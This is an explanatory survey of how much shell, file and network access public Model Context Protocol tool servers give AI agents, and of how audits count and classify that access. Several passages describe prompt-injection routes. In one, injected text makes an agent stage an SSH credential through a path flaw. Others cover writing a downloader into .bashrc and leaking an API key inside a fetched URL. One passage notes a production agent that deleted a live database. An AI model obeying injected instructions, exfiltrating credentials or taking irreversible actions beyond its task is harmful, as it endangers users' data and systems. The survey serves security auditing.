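# Measuring how much shell, file system and network power public tool servers give AI agents

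## Tool servers and the permissions they run with

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets AI applications find and use external programs. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released it in November 2024. An MCP server, or tool server, is a program that uses the protocol to offer a language model functions that act outside the conversation, such as reading a file, querying a database, fetching a web page or running a shell command. An agent here is a model that calls these functions repeatedly, using each result in its next step.

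Developers have published thousands of these servers. In *My Credentials, Please*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) collected 21,097 listings from nine registries, which are public catalogues of servers. Since 2025, researchers and companies have scanned such collections to find out how much power over a machine the servers give an agent, and what limits that power. This is hard partly because the protocol specifies in detail how a server describes a tool and how an application calls it, but places almost no limits on what the program may do once it receives the call.

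### Hosts, clients and servers

The host is the AI application the user works in, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. The server is the program that provides the tools. For each server the user connects, the host creates a component called a client, which exchanges messages only with that server. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* gives the example of Visual Studio Code running two clients, one connected to a server for Sentry (a service that collects software errors) and the other to a filesystem server. Under the protocol's design principles, no server should see into another or read the whole conversation, and the host is responsible for enforcing security policy and obtaining consent.

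A client learns what a server offers by sending a `tools/list` request. For each tool, the reply gives a declared contract, made up of a name, a plain-language description and an input schema, which is a machine-readable list of the arguments and their types. The host shows the model the contracts from all its servers. When the model's output names a tool and supplies arguments, the client sends them to the server in a `tools/call` request. The server runs the function and returns the result, usually as text, for the model to read next. In Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), for example, a tool named `get_weather` takes a city name or zip code and returns a line about temperature and cloud. Neither the contract nor the result records which files the function opened or which addresses it contacted, so anyone who has only those two has to infer this or look elsewhere.

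The current version of the specification is dated 28 July 2026. In November, in *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*, lead maintainers Delimarsky and Soria Parra (2026) set 30 March 2027 as the target date for the next version. The July version removed the opening handshake and sessions, so each request now stands alone. It allows a server's tool list to vary with the caller's authorization but not between connections, so an auditor without credentials may see fewer tools than a paying customer would.

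### One call, from the request to the disk

For example, a user might ask a coding assistant to stage the day's changes in a repository and show what is about to be committed. The host has already started Anthropic's Git MCP Server on the user's machine as a separate process, and communicates with it over standard input and output (the stdio transport). A server that runs this way is a local server. The model's output names the tool `git_add` and gives the repository path and a list of files as arguments. The host shows the user a prompt with the tool and its arguments, and the user approves. The client then sends the call to the server, which opens the repository and passes the file list to GitPython, a Python library for working with Git. GitPython reads each file and copies its bytes into Git's internal database. A second call, to `git_diff_staged`, returns the staged changes as text.

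The user approved a tool name and a few file paths, but the process that did the work had much broader access. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) describes local servers as running under the user's identity and inheriting the user's file system and process environment. The Git server could therefore open any file the user could, including SSH keys (the files that log a person in to other machines) and every other project on the disk. Huang and colleagues point out that the approval prompt does not restrict which paths the underlying process can access.

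The researchers tested this gap on the server in the example. Before version 2026.1.14, the code behind `git_add` didn't check whether the listed files were inside the repository, so a path beginning with `../` could reach files outside it. They planted a fake credential outside the repository and put its path in the file list. Staging the file and then running a diff returned the credential's contents. The flaw is now listed in the public register of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2026-27735. The prompt gave some protection, since an attentive user might have noticed the odd path, but nothing after the prompt compared the path with the repository.

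The fix stages files through Git's own command-line program, which rejects paths outside the repository. This corrects only one tool. The server process still has the user's permissions, so a mistake in another tool would run with them too. An operating-system sandbox confines the process whatever its code does. When Huang and colleagues repeated the malicious calls inside one, the server got a permission error and the credential stayed where it was. However, someone has to write and apply the sandbox's policy, and this hasn't been done in a typical local installation.

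The user in this example never asked for a credential, and the server's developer is honest. The bad path can come from a third party through prompt injection, in which text that the agent reads steers it as an instruction would. A language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and does not reliably keep them apart. If a README file, web page or bug report contains a sentence asking the assistant to stage one more file, the model may add that file to the arguments, and the server will then stage it as designed. The attacker needs access only to something the agent will read, not to the server, so the power of an honest server matters. A post on the Model Context Protocol blog (2026) describes any agent with unrestrained shell access as "one injected instruction away from exfiltration", whether the shell tool came through MCP or was part of the host from the start. Injection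 does not always succeed. Huang and colleagues begin their tests at the tool call and assume that the agent makes it, so their results show what a server permits once the agent has been steered, not how often injection succeeds.

### When the server runs elsewhere

A remote server runs on its operator's machine, and the client reaches it over HTTP. A shell tool on a remote server runs its commands on that machine. It cannot access the user's disk, except for any contents the agent sends in the arguments. Padilla lists the operator's exposed assets as the data behind the server, the internal network the server can contact, and the host machine.

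Attackers also reach local and remote servers differently. An attacker on another network cannot reach a local stdio server directly and has to go through the agent. A remote server without access controls will answer anyone who finds its address, with no agent involved. Padilla confirmed 640 such internet-facing servers in July 2026 and counted 687 tool instances on them that offered shell execution without access controls. One server can contribute several of these tools. The shells belong to the servers' operators, so the count doesn't measure how many users' laptops are open to an agent.

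Remote servers still put users at risk, because they often act on accounts that matter to those users. The Agentic AI Foundation describes a shared tool server as being in the "classic confused-deputy position". The server uses its own credentials on behalf of many callers, and a caller may get it to use them for something that caller isn't allowed to do. As a baseline, the foundation advises that the server's token should reach only what its tools need. This is similar to limiting a local process to one folder.

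In the protocol, "server" means the program, wherever it runs, and developers can often run the same code locally or remotely. A shell call found in a repository may therefore give an agent control of the user's machine or of a disposable container in a data centre, and the source code alone does not always show which.

### What the protocol offers for limiting power

The Model Context Protocol's closest thing to a limit on file access is roots, a list of directories that a client can send to a server as relevant to the work. Model Context Protocol's *Roots* (2026) describes them as "informational guidance rather than an access-control mechanism" and only recommends that servers respect them. Model Context Protocol's *Provide roots*, part of the documentation for the protocol's TypeScript software kit, adds that the kit never enforces the list on either the client or the server, and that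 the server still accesses the file system with its own permissions.

The July 2026 version deprecated roots. The Model Context Protocol project proposed this on the grounds that few clients implement roots, few servers rely on them, and servers need not respect them. Roots remain in the specification for at least twelve months after the July release, so the version planned for March 2027 should still contain them. The changelog of the Model Context Protocol (2026) suggests passing directories or files through tool arguments, resource addresses or the server's configuration instead. For an audit, this moves the evidence of an intended folder from a common protocol message to settings that each server arranges in its own way.

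Behavioural annotations are labels that a developer attaches to a tool, such as read-only or destructive. The Model Context Protocol (2025) added them in its March 2025 revision. A host can use them to decide when to interrupt the user. The labels do not restrict what the code does, so a tool marked read-only can still delete files. The specification therefore requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The accuracy of the labels in practice has to be measured.

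The same revision added authorization based on OAuth, a standard that lets a user grant a program limited access to an account without sharing a password. It applies to remote servers, where it controls who may call and, if the operator chooses, which tools each caller sees. Padilla notes that the specification makes OAuth optional and found none on 91.8% of the 414 servers tested. Some of those servers may require an API key instead, which the protocol also supports, so the figure doesn't show how many are open to everyone. Authorization also does not limit what the server process can do while it carries out a call.

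The Model Context Protocol's rules for tools say that servers "MUST" validate their inputs and implement proper access controls, which is a requirement, and that clients "SHOULD" show the arguments to the user and ask for confirmation of sensitive operations, which is a recommendation. But the protocol has no standard field where a server can state which folder a tool is limited to, so a client has nothing to check the requirement against. Huang and colleagues conclude that the specification leaves enforcement of each tool's file limits entirely to servers and hosts. They propose adding a field called `fs_scope` to the `tools/list` reply. It would state where a tool may read and write, so that the client could show this to the user before approval and then enforce it. For now, any limits on a server are set by its launch settings, its source code, the account it runs under or a sandbox around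 it.

### Capability, missing scope and vulnerability

Studies of tool servers often use "dangerous" or "exposed" to describe quite different kinds of findings. Here, a capability is a kind of effect that a tool can have, though the specification also uses the word for the protocol features that a client or server supports. For example, a tool might run shell commands inside a container, only from a short list its developer allows, and mention both limits in its description. This tool has the capability to run commands, and it works as intended. Counting such tools shows how common shell access is but doesn't identify flaws.

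A capability lacks scope when its only limit is the permissions of the account the server runs under. For example, a local file tool might read any path it receives. The tool may have an accurate description and no bug to report, but an agent using it can still read the user's SSH keys, and one sentence injected into the agent's input may be enough to make it do so.

A vulnerability is a failure to enforce a limit that the developer or operator intended. The Filesystem MCP Server, one of the protocol's reference examples, accepts a list of allowed folders and is supposed to stay inside them. An earlier version checked only whether the requested path began with the same characters as an allowed one. With `/home/ana/notes` on the list, a request for a file in `/home/ana/notes-private` would pass the check. This error, CVE-2025-53110, could be repaired by making the code enforce the existing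 limit.

Huang and colleagues give a formal version of this last idea, and it shows why the kinds of finding come apart. For a tool *t* and a set of arguments *a*, let E(*t*, *a*) be the file reads and writes that the call causes. Let Reach(*t*) be all such effects taken together, over every set of arguments that an attacker can steer. Let B(*t*; *d*) be the reads and writes that the tool's declared contract and its deployment *d* justify, where the deployment includes the launch configuration and the intended workspace. The tool has the flaw that they study, which they call filesystem capability laundering, when

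Reach(*t*) ⊈ B(*t*; *d*),

that is, when an attacker can bring about at least one effect that the contract and the deployment do not justify. Now apply this to the file tool that reads any path. If its contract and its deployment allow arbitrary paths, B covers the whole disk, nothing in Reach falls outside it, and the tool passes. A search for vulnerabilities will clear the tool that gives an agent the most. A count of capabilities will make the opposite mistake and put that tool in the same column as one that keeps strictly to a single folder.

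Of the 4,806 servers that the study sorted, 2,131 (44.3%) had at least one sign of a file capability, according to a language model's reading of their tools. The researchers ran the suspicious tools against planted files and confirmed 150 cases in which a call went beyond its inferred limit. Each case is a pair of a tool and a policy, and the cases come only from servers that the team could install and test, so dividing 150 by 2,131 does not give a valid rate. Neither number is a count of the servers that leave the whole disk open by design.

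The intended limit, B, has to be inferred because nobody publishes it in a standard form. Huang and colleagues treat a launch setting or a documented workspace as strong evidence of intent. They treat a tool's name as weak evidence, because a name like `read_build_log` suggests a narrow purpose but doesn't specify a folder. They did not measure how accurate their inferred limits were. Whether a tool is classed as missing scope or as vulnerable depends on this inference. The old code of `git_add` had no folder check, and this counts as a vulnerability because a command for staging files in a repository implies that the files belong to the repository.

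## Which servers are counted, and in what unit

To calculate what share of servers offer shell access, researchers need a list of all servers, but nobody keeps a complete one, and the protocol does not require developers to register their servers anywhere. Most audits therefore start from registries. Some registries store the servers' files. One of these is npm, the main package store for JavaScript code, and most of its packages have nothing to do with MCP. Other registries hold only a name, a description and a link, nearly always to a repository on the code-hosting site GitHub.

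### Li and Gao's crawl

Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, assembled one of the earliest large collections of servers. They started from a directory of 27 registries, which is run by the agent software maker Mastra, and looked for registries that held many servers, let visitors see all of them and accepted submissions. They chose five. Four of these, mcp.so, MCP Market, MCP Store and Pulse MCP, hold only links, while the fifth, Smithery, stores files. npm was their sixth source.

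For the four link-based registries, their program read the index, opened each server's page and tried its link. Smithery supplied its data through an API. npm has no category for MCP servers, so they searched its packages for the keyword "mcp" and kept those that depended on a known MCP software kit. They describe this check in detail only for npm, so the entries from the other registries may include projects that are not servers.

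The crawl ran in late June and early July 2025 and produced 67,057 entries. Four link-based registries supplied 52,539 of them, and 99.16% of those pointed to GitHub. Li and Gao found 1,379 dead links, about 2.6%. The share was 6.75% on mcp.so but only 0.14% on Pulse MCP. MCP Store had few dead links, but 4.25% of its entries led to empty repositories. More than 70% of all servers were written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript, and Python was the most common language in every registry.

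A dead entry can also become dangerous. GitHub frees a deleted account's name after 90 days, and 212 of the dead links pointed to accounts whose names anyone could register. A new owner could recreate the missing repository, and the registry would list the new code under the old entry.

Li and Gao note that some of the 67,057 entries link to the same repository, so the number of different programs is smaller. The total also predates the official MCP registry, whose records begin in September 2025. According to *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), that registry alone grew from 3,510 to 18,966 active servers between 30 April and 28 July 2026.

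### Entries that are not servers, and copies

A working link doesn't always lead to a working project. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, crawled six markets between late July and mid-September 2025 and kept 8,060 of 16,950 server entries. They kept 43.4% of the entries on mcp.so, where Li and Gao had found more than nine in ten links alive weeks earlier. The two teams applied different tests. Guo and colleagues also excluded placeholder repositories, unmodified templates, projects with no commit for twelve months, and forks (copies of a repository under another account) with no changes of their own. They flagged projects with fewer than five source files for review.

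They checked 500 entries by hand and put the filter's accuracy at 93.5%. They also report that 21.9% of the servers they kept had been inactive for more than a year, though their own rule should have excluded those servers. A project untouched since September 2024 would also predate the protocol's release that November. Either the activity figures are wrong or the filter let through many projects that were never MCP servers.

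Removing copies shrinks the count further. An, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking MCP Security*, gathered 156,842 entries from ten sources. Dropping empty projects, documentation, and code that did not use the server part of an MCP development kit left 113,927, and merging entries with the same repository address left 64,611. They then traced forks through GitHub's records, and other copies through links in README files and project descriptions, which left 46,327 distinct projects, less than a third of the original number. One template for servers on Cloudflare's hosting platform accounted for 537 identical entries.

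The largest crawl, reported in *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (Tang, Chen and Xiao, 2026), covered 17 marketplaces. Its 368,754 valid listings came from 124,267 projects, so each project was listed about three times on average. The team merged listings only when they led to the same repository, so forks count as separate projects. The project total is therefore comparable to An and colleagues' 64,611, not their 46,327.

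Matching addresses also misses code that a developer has copied into a new repository without saying so. *Evaluating Tool Cloning in Agentic-AI Ecosystems* (2026) compared the code itself and found groups of up to 38 highly similar repositories, though not all of these candidates would be true copies. Matching addresses can also merge separate servers, because one repository can hold several. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, scanned 14,353 servers from 13,051 repositories, so counting one server per repository would have left out 1,302.

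### Missing code and servers that do not start

Kraishan's study began with all 21,643 servers in the official registry in August 2026. Of these, 4,453 had no usable GitHub address. Another 2,548 pointed to repositories that no longer existed, and 263 yielded no files within the study's download limits. After these and a few other failures, 66.3% of the registry remained.

Kraishan's program fetched at most 40 files per repository, and only configuration files and source code in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript. A server written in Go could therefore enter the scanned population because of a configuration file, even though none of its Go code was scanned. The scan would miss any shell call in that code and count the server as clean.

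Audits that run servers lose a different group, the servers that do not start. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 servers at random from the active npm packages that the official registry lists as local stdio servers, and launched each one once, without credentials or repairs. Of these, 195 (48.8%) completed the opening handshake that protocol versions before July 2026 require. Of the rest, 150 failed the handshake, 53 needed credentials, and two packages were unavailable. In a hand-picked set of 24 reference and popular servers, 16 (66.7%) started. That set is small, but one would expect such servers to start more often, and many published tests rely on similar sets.

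An and colleagues had language-model agents try to repair the servers that failed by writing the missing installation files, reading the error messages and trying again, up to five times per server. This got 37,288 of the 64,611 servers (57.7%) running. Missing credentials and missing outside infrastructure, such as a database or cluster, caused 63.6% of the remaining failures. Afsar found more broken servers than locked ones, which is consistent with these results because An and colleagues' agents had already repaired many of the broken ones.

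Servers that need credentials usually act on someone's account, such as a mailbox or a cloud service. A shell or file tool often needs only the machine it runs on. A sample of servers that start without credentials therefore probably overstates shell and file access and understates power over online accounts, though neither study tested this.

Counting only servers that start also favours certain languages. Of the 21,097 servers that Huang and colleagues catalogued, 7,222 reached the start-up test. Among those, 86.3% of the Python servers started, as did 72.7% of those for Node, the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser. The rates were 34.2% for C#, 23.5% for Go and 11.9% for Rust. A single command can usually download and launch a published Node or Python package, while the other languages often require the user to install the right tools and compile the code first. After the test,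 Node and Python made up 97% of the collection. Tang and colleagues' crawl reads source code without starting any servers, and Python, TypeScript and JavaScript account for about 80% of its projects. The two crawls cover different registries, so the comparison is rough.

Audits are often biased toward JavaScript and Python before anyone launches a server. Crawlers that search package registries tend to pick npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python, and many scanners parse only those languages. An audit can therefore miss a shell tool written in Rust at several stages.

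Audits of local packages also miss servers that exist only as remote services, which made up 49.7% of the official registry in Afsar's count of 22 August 2026. The npm packages that Afsar could launch made up 30.7%, down from 35.1% in mid-July.

### Servers, tools, code locations, endpoints and downloads

"Server" can mean a listing, a repository, a package or one version of a package. Kraishan's 21,643 servers, for example, had 72,606 version records. Counting tools instead of servers gives large servers more weight. Afsar's running servers offered a median of 8 tools and a maximum of 300. An and colleagues found one server with 8,816 tools, which its developer had assembled from 1,061 other projects.

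Scanners flag places in the source code where a rule matched. Kraishan's scanner flagged 4,719 such locations in 2,183 servers. This number can't be read directly as a number of tools. Huang and colleagues point out that one helper function can serve several tools, so a single flagged line may affect all of them.

Units are easy to confuse even within one paper. Li and Gao give 4.44% as the rate of vulnerable servers on mcp.so. They divide 377 servers by 8,484, which the paper describes as the number of extracted tools. The corresponding figure for MCP Store is 12,541, which would be less than one tool for each of its more than 20,000 listed servers. Both figures are probably counts of servers from which the program managed to extract tools. If so, 4.44% is the share of those servers that are vulnerable.

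A running endpoint is a network address where a live server answers. One program can run at many addresses, and a listed address may not answer. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) reports that 76 of 179 listed endpoints (42.5%) accepted a connection. The sample deliberately mixed heavily and rarely used servers, so this percentage is not an estimate for either registry in the study as a whole. Afsar cites Padilla's finding that 41.6% of confirmed internet-facing servers disappeared within three days.

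A download is one retrieval of a package from a store, and it is the unit closest to installation. To see how much the choice of unit matters, suppose ten servers have 100 tools between them. Server A has 41 tools, all of which run shell commands, and receives 1% of downloads. Server B has one tool, which also runs shell commands, and receives 80%. The other eight servers have 58 tools in total, none of which can run a command, and receive the remaining 19%.

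All the shares in this example come from one formula:

share = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₁₀s₁₀) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₁₀)

Here *w* is the weight given to a server. If we count servers, every *w* is 1, and *s* is 1 for a server with any shell tool and 0 for any other. If we count by downloads, *s* stays the same and *w* is the server's number of downloads. If we count tools, *w* is the server's number of tools and *s* is the fraction of them that run shell commands. The last column of the table shows the result if Server B is written in Rust and the auditor can't get it to start.

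| Unit | Shell access, all ten servers | Shell access, without Server B |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | 42 of 100 (42%) | 41 of 99 (41%) |
| Servers | 2 of 10 (20%) | 1 of 9 (11%) |
| Downloads | 81% | 5% |

Losing Server B hardly changes the share of tools, so an auditor who counts only tools would see no sign that the sample is missing the server most people install. A scanner might produce another number. If all 41 tools on Server A pass their commands through one helper function, the scanner would flag one location there and one on Server B.

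### Weighting by use

An equal-weight count of servers describes what developers have published. It gives a server that nobody has installed the same influence as a widely installed one, so it is a poor guide to the tools on users' machines. Servers differ greatly in popularity. An and colleagues found that 78.26% of server repositories had fewer than 10 stars (GitHub's public bookmarks), while 386 had at least 5,000.

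Weighting whole servers by their downloads is a sensible way to estimate how many users are exposed. Someone who installs a server for its calendar functions also gives the agent any shell tool the server includes, unless they switch that tool off. Weighting by downloads also reduces the effect of copies on the total, because a fork that nobody installs adds almost nothing.

Downloads are an imperfect measure of use because they count retrievals, not people. Li and Gao note that a common launch command, `npx`, fetches the newest version of a package whenever a configuration asks for the latest one, so one person can generate many downloads. A download-weighted figure also leaves out remote servers, which need no download, and code that users copy straight from GitHub.

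Stars cover more servers, but people also star repositories for reasons unrelated to MCP. The most-starred repository in An and colleagues' collection, with over 195,000 stars, is n8n, a general workflow-automation product.

Configuration files are more direct evidence that somebody has set up a server. *MCP-Eco* (2026) searched GitHub for the files in which users tell a host which servers to start, and found 45,529 signs of use in 16,165 repositories. This method finds only public configurations. A developer may share such a file with a team as part of a project, but someone who adds a server to a desktop assistant has little reason to put the file on GitHub.

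## The categories into which tools are sorted

The ten-server example assumed that people agree on which tools give an agent shell access, and they mostly do for tools that run any command they receive. Audits also count tools that touch files, networks and databases, but researchers sort these using different lists of categories, each made for its own purpose. Two studies can therefore put the same tool in different categories, or one can leave it out, without either being wrong.

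### Four sets of categories

In *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) read server code by hand and sorted the machine resources it uses into four kinds. File resources are the files and directories that a server reads, writes or lists. Network resources cover web requests, lasting connections and the lookups that turn a site's name into an address. System resources cover processes, hardware, calls that run shell commands, and environment variables, which are settings that a program inherits when it starts. Memory resources cover shared memory, memory inspection and data exchange between running processes.

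Li and colleagues count a server under every resource its code uses. They call each of these a threat, but they are really capabilities, since a server that opens a file for a good reason counts too. Reading and writing share one class, so a log viewer gets the same label as a tool that overwrites files. The memory class, which applied to only 25 of 2,562 servers, mixes coding flaws with capabilities. Its example calls include `strcpy`, a C function that can write past the end of the space set aside for it, and `ctypes.CDLL`, which lets a Python program load a compiled library and run its code.

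*Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) is for someone who is about to install a server and needs to know what to lock down. Its scanner, mcp-sec-audit, sorts capabilities into six families: `file_read`, `file_write`, `command_exec`, `network_outbound`, `network_inbound` and `env_access` (for environment variables). It also gives advice on the capabilities it finds. For file access, it recommends giving the server only the folders it needs, read-only if possible.

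The scanner also reports `prompt_injection`, `tool_sequence_hijack` and `param_override`. These are ways of attacking an agent, and having one in its description doesn't give a tool any power over the machine. Yet the published results put all nine labels in one column headed "Capability", and on a benchmark of poisoned tool descriptions these three made up 283 of the 663 findings. They would fit better in a list of threats, such as the one in *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), which has separate entries for excessive permissions and command injection.

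*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examines how far agents have moved from looking things up to changing things. It sorts tools into three classes taken from a taxonomy by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the conversation, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Stein also separates narrow tools, which work in a constrained environment such as one company's API, from general tools, which work in an open one such as the web or a whole computer. Searching Ticketmaster is narrow perception, and searching the internet is general perception. Sending cryptocurrency through Coinbase is narrow action, and controlling a user's mouse is general action. Each tool is classed separately as perception, reasoning or action, but the narrow or general label is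 given to the server and applies to all of its tools.

*Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) studies how injected text can make an agent leak private data, and it sorts tools into three classes, one for each step of the leak. An external ingestion tool brings in text from outside, which an attacker may have written. A privacy access tool reads sensitive local files or personal data such as contacts and chat history. A network access tool can send or publish arbitrary text to an outside address. A tool may have several of these labels, or none if it contributes to none of the steps.

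*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) sorts tools into six classes. One is database access, which none of the four sets above includes, and the others include file access, web access and terminal execution. The shares for the six classes add up to 99.8%, so the paper seems to put each tool in only one class. A tool that runs commands would then count under terminal execution but not file access, even though it can read any file the server can.

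### Six tools under the four sets

The table applies the definitions to six tools. `run_command` runs any shell command, `read_file` and `write_file` accept any path, and `fetch_url` downloads text from any address. `query_database` sends a database a query in SQL, the usual database language. `git_add` stages files in a repository. Zhao and colleagues label close equivalents of `run_command`, `read_file`, `fetch_url` and `query_database`, and Stein names `read_file` as an example of perception. Most of the other entries come from applying the written definitions to what each tool does.

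| Tool | Li and colleagues | mcp-sec-audit | Stein | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `run_command` | System | `command_exec` | Action, general | All three classes |
| `read_file` | File | `file_read` | Perception, general | Privacy access |
| `write_file` | File | `file_write` | Action, general | None |
| `fetch_url` | Network | `network_outbound` | Perception, general | External ingestion |
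| `query_database` | Network or file | No family of its own | Perception, narrow | Privacy access |
| `git_add` | File | `file_read`, `file_write` | Action, narrow | None |

The disagreement over `run_command` is about whether a label should cover only what a tool does directly or also what someone can do through it. Li and colleagues, like mcp-sec-audit, record only the direct operation, starting a command. Zhao and colleagues point out that a command can download a page, print a configuration file or upload a stolen key, so they give the tool all three labels. The choice affects totals. In the table, two of the six tools have the `file_write` label, but at least three can change files, including `run_command`. To count the tools that can write to the disk, an auditor has to add the command tools to those labelled `file_write`, without counting any tool twice.

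The sets mostly agree on `read_file`, though Stein's material contains a conflict. The instructions to the language model that sorted the tools put "file operations" under code execution, a branch of action. The model could therefore class a file reader as perception or as action, depending on whether it follows that phrase or the general definition.

Zhao and colleagues give `write_file` no label because writing a local file neither collects private data nor sends it anywhere. They discuss file writing separately, as a different kind of attack, so the missing label doesn't mean that the tool is harmless.

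The category sets treat the direction of `fetch_url` differently. The "outbound" in `network_outbound` appears to describe who opens the connection, which here is the server. Zhao and colleagues go by the direction of the data, which comes in when a page is fetched. Li and colleagues' network class does not distinguish direction.

A database query does not fit neatly into the first two sets. If the database runs on another machine, the query uses the network. If it is an SQLite database, which is a file on disk, the query reads or writes a file. Neither label would show that the tool can read a company's customer records. The privacy access label comes closer. Stein's instructions list database queries as perception and an internal database as a constrained environment, so they class the tool as narrow perception, in the same cell as the ticket search. That label is reasonable for a query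 that only reads, but SQL queries can also delete data.

`git_add` both reads and writes files, so both file families apply. But before its repair, the tool did this through GitPython, and Li and colleagues' scanner skips third-party libraries, so the scanner might find no file operation in the tool's own code. The repaired version calls Git's command-line program, which arguably adds `command_exec`, the label that `run_command` has, although the agent cannot choose which program runs. Under Stein's definitions, "narrow" seems right for a server that deals only with repositories, but a rater could defend "general" by treating the server as file system access. Human raters agreed with the model's choice between narrow and general 72% of the time, compared with 81% for perception, reasoning and action. Under Zhao and colleagues' definitions, `git_add` gets no label on its own, because only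 `git_diff_staged` returns the file contents.

### Where one kind of power turns into another

Some of these disagreements go deeper than wording, because what a tool can bring about depends on things outside the tool.

Zhao and colleagues describe an attack in which a message in a shared chat channel leads an agent to add a line to `.bashrc`, a file of commands that the shell runs at the start of every session. The line downloads and runs the attacker's script. The tool only writes text, and the shell executes it later. A host's MCP configuration file is a similar target, because its entries for local servers contain launch commands. So whether a file write becomes code execution depends on which files the tool can change and what other programs do with them. A tool limited to a folder of notes is probably safe in this respect. Limiting it to a software project helps less, because developers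 run the code, tests and build scripts in the project.

A fetch can also send data. Suppose injected text tells the agent to fetch a page on the attacker's site, with the user's API key attached to the end of the address. The attacker's server receives the whole address, including the key. By Zhao and colleagues' definition, a tool that accepts any address is therefore also a network access tool. But of the 487 external ingestion tools that they confirmed, only six also have the network access label. Many of the others may contact a single fixed service, which would explain part of the gap. The test procedure may explain some of the rest. The researchers tested a tool only for the classes suggested by an analysis of its description, so a fetch tool labelled only as ingestion at that step was never tested for whether it could send data.

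The power of a database tool depends largely on its credentials. With a read-only account, `query_database` can reveal data but not change it. With the owner's account, the same code and description let an agent delete every table. In the database system PostgreSQL, the most privileged accounts can also run operating-system commands through the database. The tool could therefore belong in perception, action or command execution, depending on launch settings that may not appear in its description or source code. Stein refers to a production agent that deleted a live database, and notes that such incidents happened because the agents had tools for irreversible actions.

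Browser control is even harder to place. A `browser_click` tool takes a position on a page, and the same call may open a menu or confirm a payment. Most of the sets would record only that the tool uses the network or starts a program. Stein's set classes it as general-purpose computer use, but this doesn't show what the agent can reach either. That depends on which sites the browser can open and where the user is logged in. Stein gives the example of Google Drive, which ChatGPT can reach through a dedicated Drive tool, a browser tool with the user's login, or code with an access token. An audit that counted only Drive tools would miss the other two routes.

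Stein argues that narrow tools are easier to govern, because a tool that transfers cryptocurrency has a clear purpose and a clear risk, while a browser can download a necessary file or malware. Similarly, the coding agent Claude Code has settings that allow or block specific tools but ask the user to review calls to riskier general ones, such as fetching web data. If agents do most of their work through general tools, users must review more calls, and counting tools reveals less about what the agents are doing. Stein accepts this limit and suggests also tracking published skills, which are written workflows that tell an agent how to use its tools for a particular task.

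### Recording scope

A copy of `read_file` limited to a single folder gets the same label from Li and colleagues as a copy that can read the whole disk, and mcp-sec-audit also labels the two alike. Stein classes both as perception tools. Zhao and colleagues class both as privacy access tools, unless their reviewers decide that the folder holds nothing sensitive. Those reviewers did consider how much a complicated tool could reach, but the label does not record what they found.

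In an example from the mcp-sec-audit documentation, a developer scans a server that reads local financial reports. The scanner flags `file_read` as high risk and recommends restricting the folder, but the label itself doesn't include scope. The scanner's total score is a weighted sum of its confidence in each capability, so it doesn't directly account for how much of the disk a tool can reach.

Of the four sets of categories, Stein's distinction between narrow and general comes closest to scope, but it has only two values. A weather lookup is narrow, and so is a tool that can empty a cryptocurrency wallet. In Stein's instructions, an example server with almost no documentation is labeled open, so "general" can mean either that a server reaches a great deal or that its reach could not be determined. Under the same instructions, the model also describes in a phrase what each server can reach,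 and one sample answer is read-only access to a user's connected bank accounts. These free-text descriptions do record scope, but the published categories reduce them to a yes or no.

The protocol's own annotations have the same limitation. *mcpscan cli*, the package page of a scanner, lists them as `readOnlyHint`, `destructiveHint`, `idempotentHint` and `openWorldHint`, and none of the four can hold a folder name or a list of permitted sites. By contrast, the `fs_scope` field that Huang and colleagues proposed after testing `git_add` would hold folders. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of MCP security, describes a design called ETDI, in which each tool receives a token that encodes rights such as read-only access and is valid only for those rights. The system that checks the token can then enforce them.

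A complete label needs at least four fields. The action is what the tool does directly, such as reading, writing, running or sending. The target is the kind of thing it acts on, such as files, database rows or web hosts. The limit is the boundary around the targets and whatever enforces it, since naming a folder in the description doesn't by itself restrict access. The last field is who chooses the target within that boundary, which may be the developer in the code, the operator at launch or the agent in each call. Injected text can directly determine the target only when the agent chooses it.

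| Tool and set-up | Action | Target | Limit | Who chooses the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `read_file`, whole disk | Read | Files | Account permissions only | Agent |
| `read_file`, one folder | Read | Files | The folder, which the server's code checks | Agent, inside the folder |
| `query_database`, read-only account | Read | Database rows | Tables the account may read | Operator picks the database, agent the rows |
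| `get_weather` | Send a place name and read the reply | Weather service | One host, fixed in the code | Developer |
| `git_add`, after the fix | Read and write | Files and Git's database | The repository, which Git checks | Agent picks the repository and the files |

The first two rows would look nearly the same under the four sets, but they now differ in the limit and in how freely the agent chooses. The weather tool sends text to an outside host, but an attacker can't use it to receive stolen data at an address of his own.

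The last row shows why the fourth field is necessary. The same Git server had a tool called `git_init`, which created a repository in whatever directory the agent named. Huang and colleagues describe how a steered agent could turn a sensitive directory into a repository, then stage its files and display them. A check that only confirmed that each file was inside the repository would have passed them all, so it is a weak limit if the agent can choose or create the repository. The researchers conclude that `git_init` needs its own check, against the workspace the operator intended.

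Stein suggests that finer categories might also record how long an action's effects last, whether anyone can reverse it, how much it changes and how serious its consequences are. These categories would help an auditor decide which tools to examine first, but they do not replace the limit. Deleting one temporary file and deleting a whole home directory may be equally irreversible.

An auditor often can't determine every field. Source code usually shows the action, and a tool's input schema often shows whether the agent chooses the target. The limit, however, may be set only in the configuration on a user's machine, in which case the auditor should record it as "unknown" rather than "none".

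## Reading capabilities from source code

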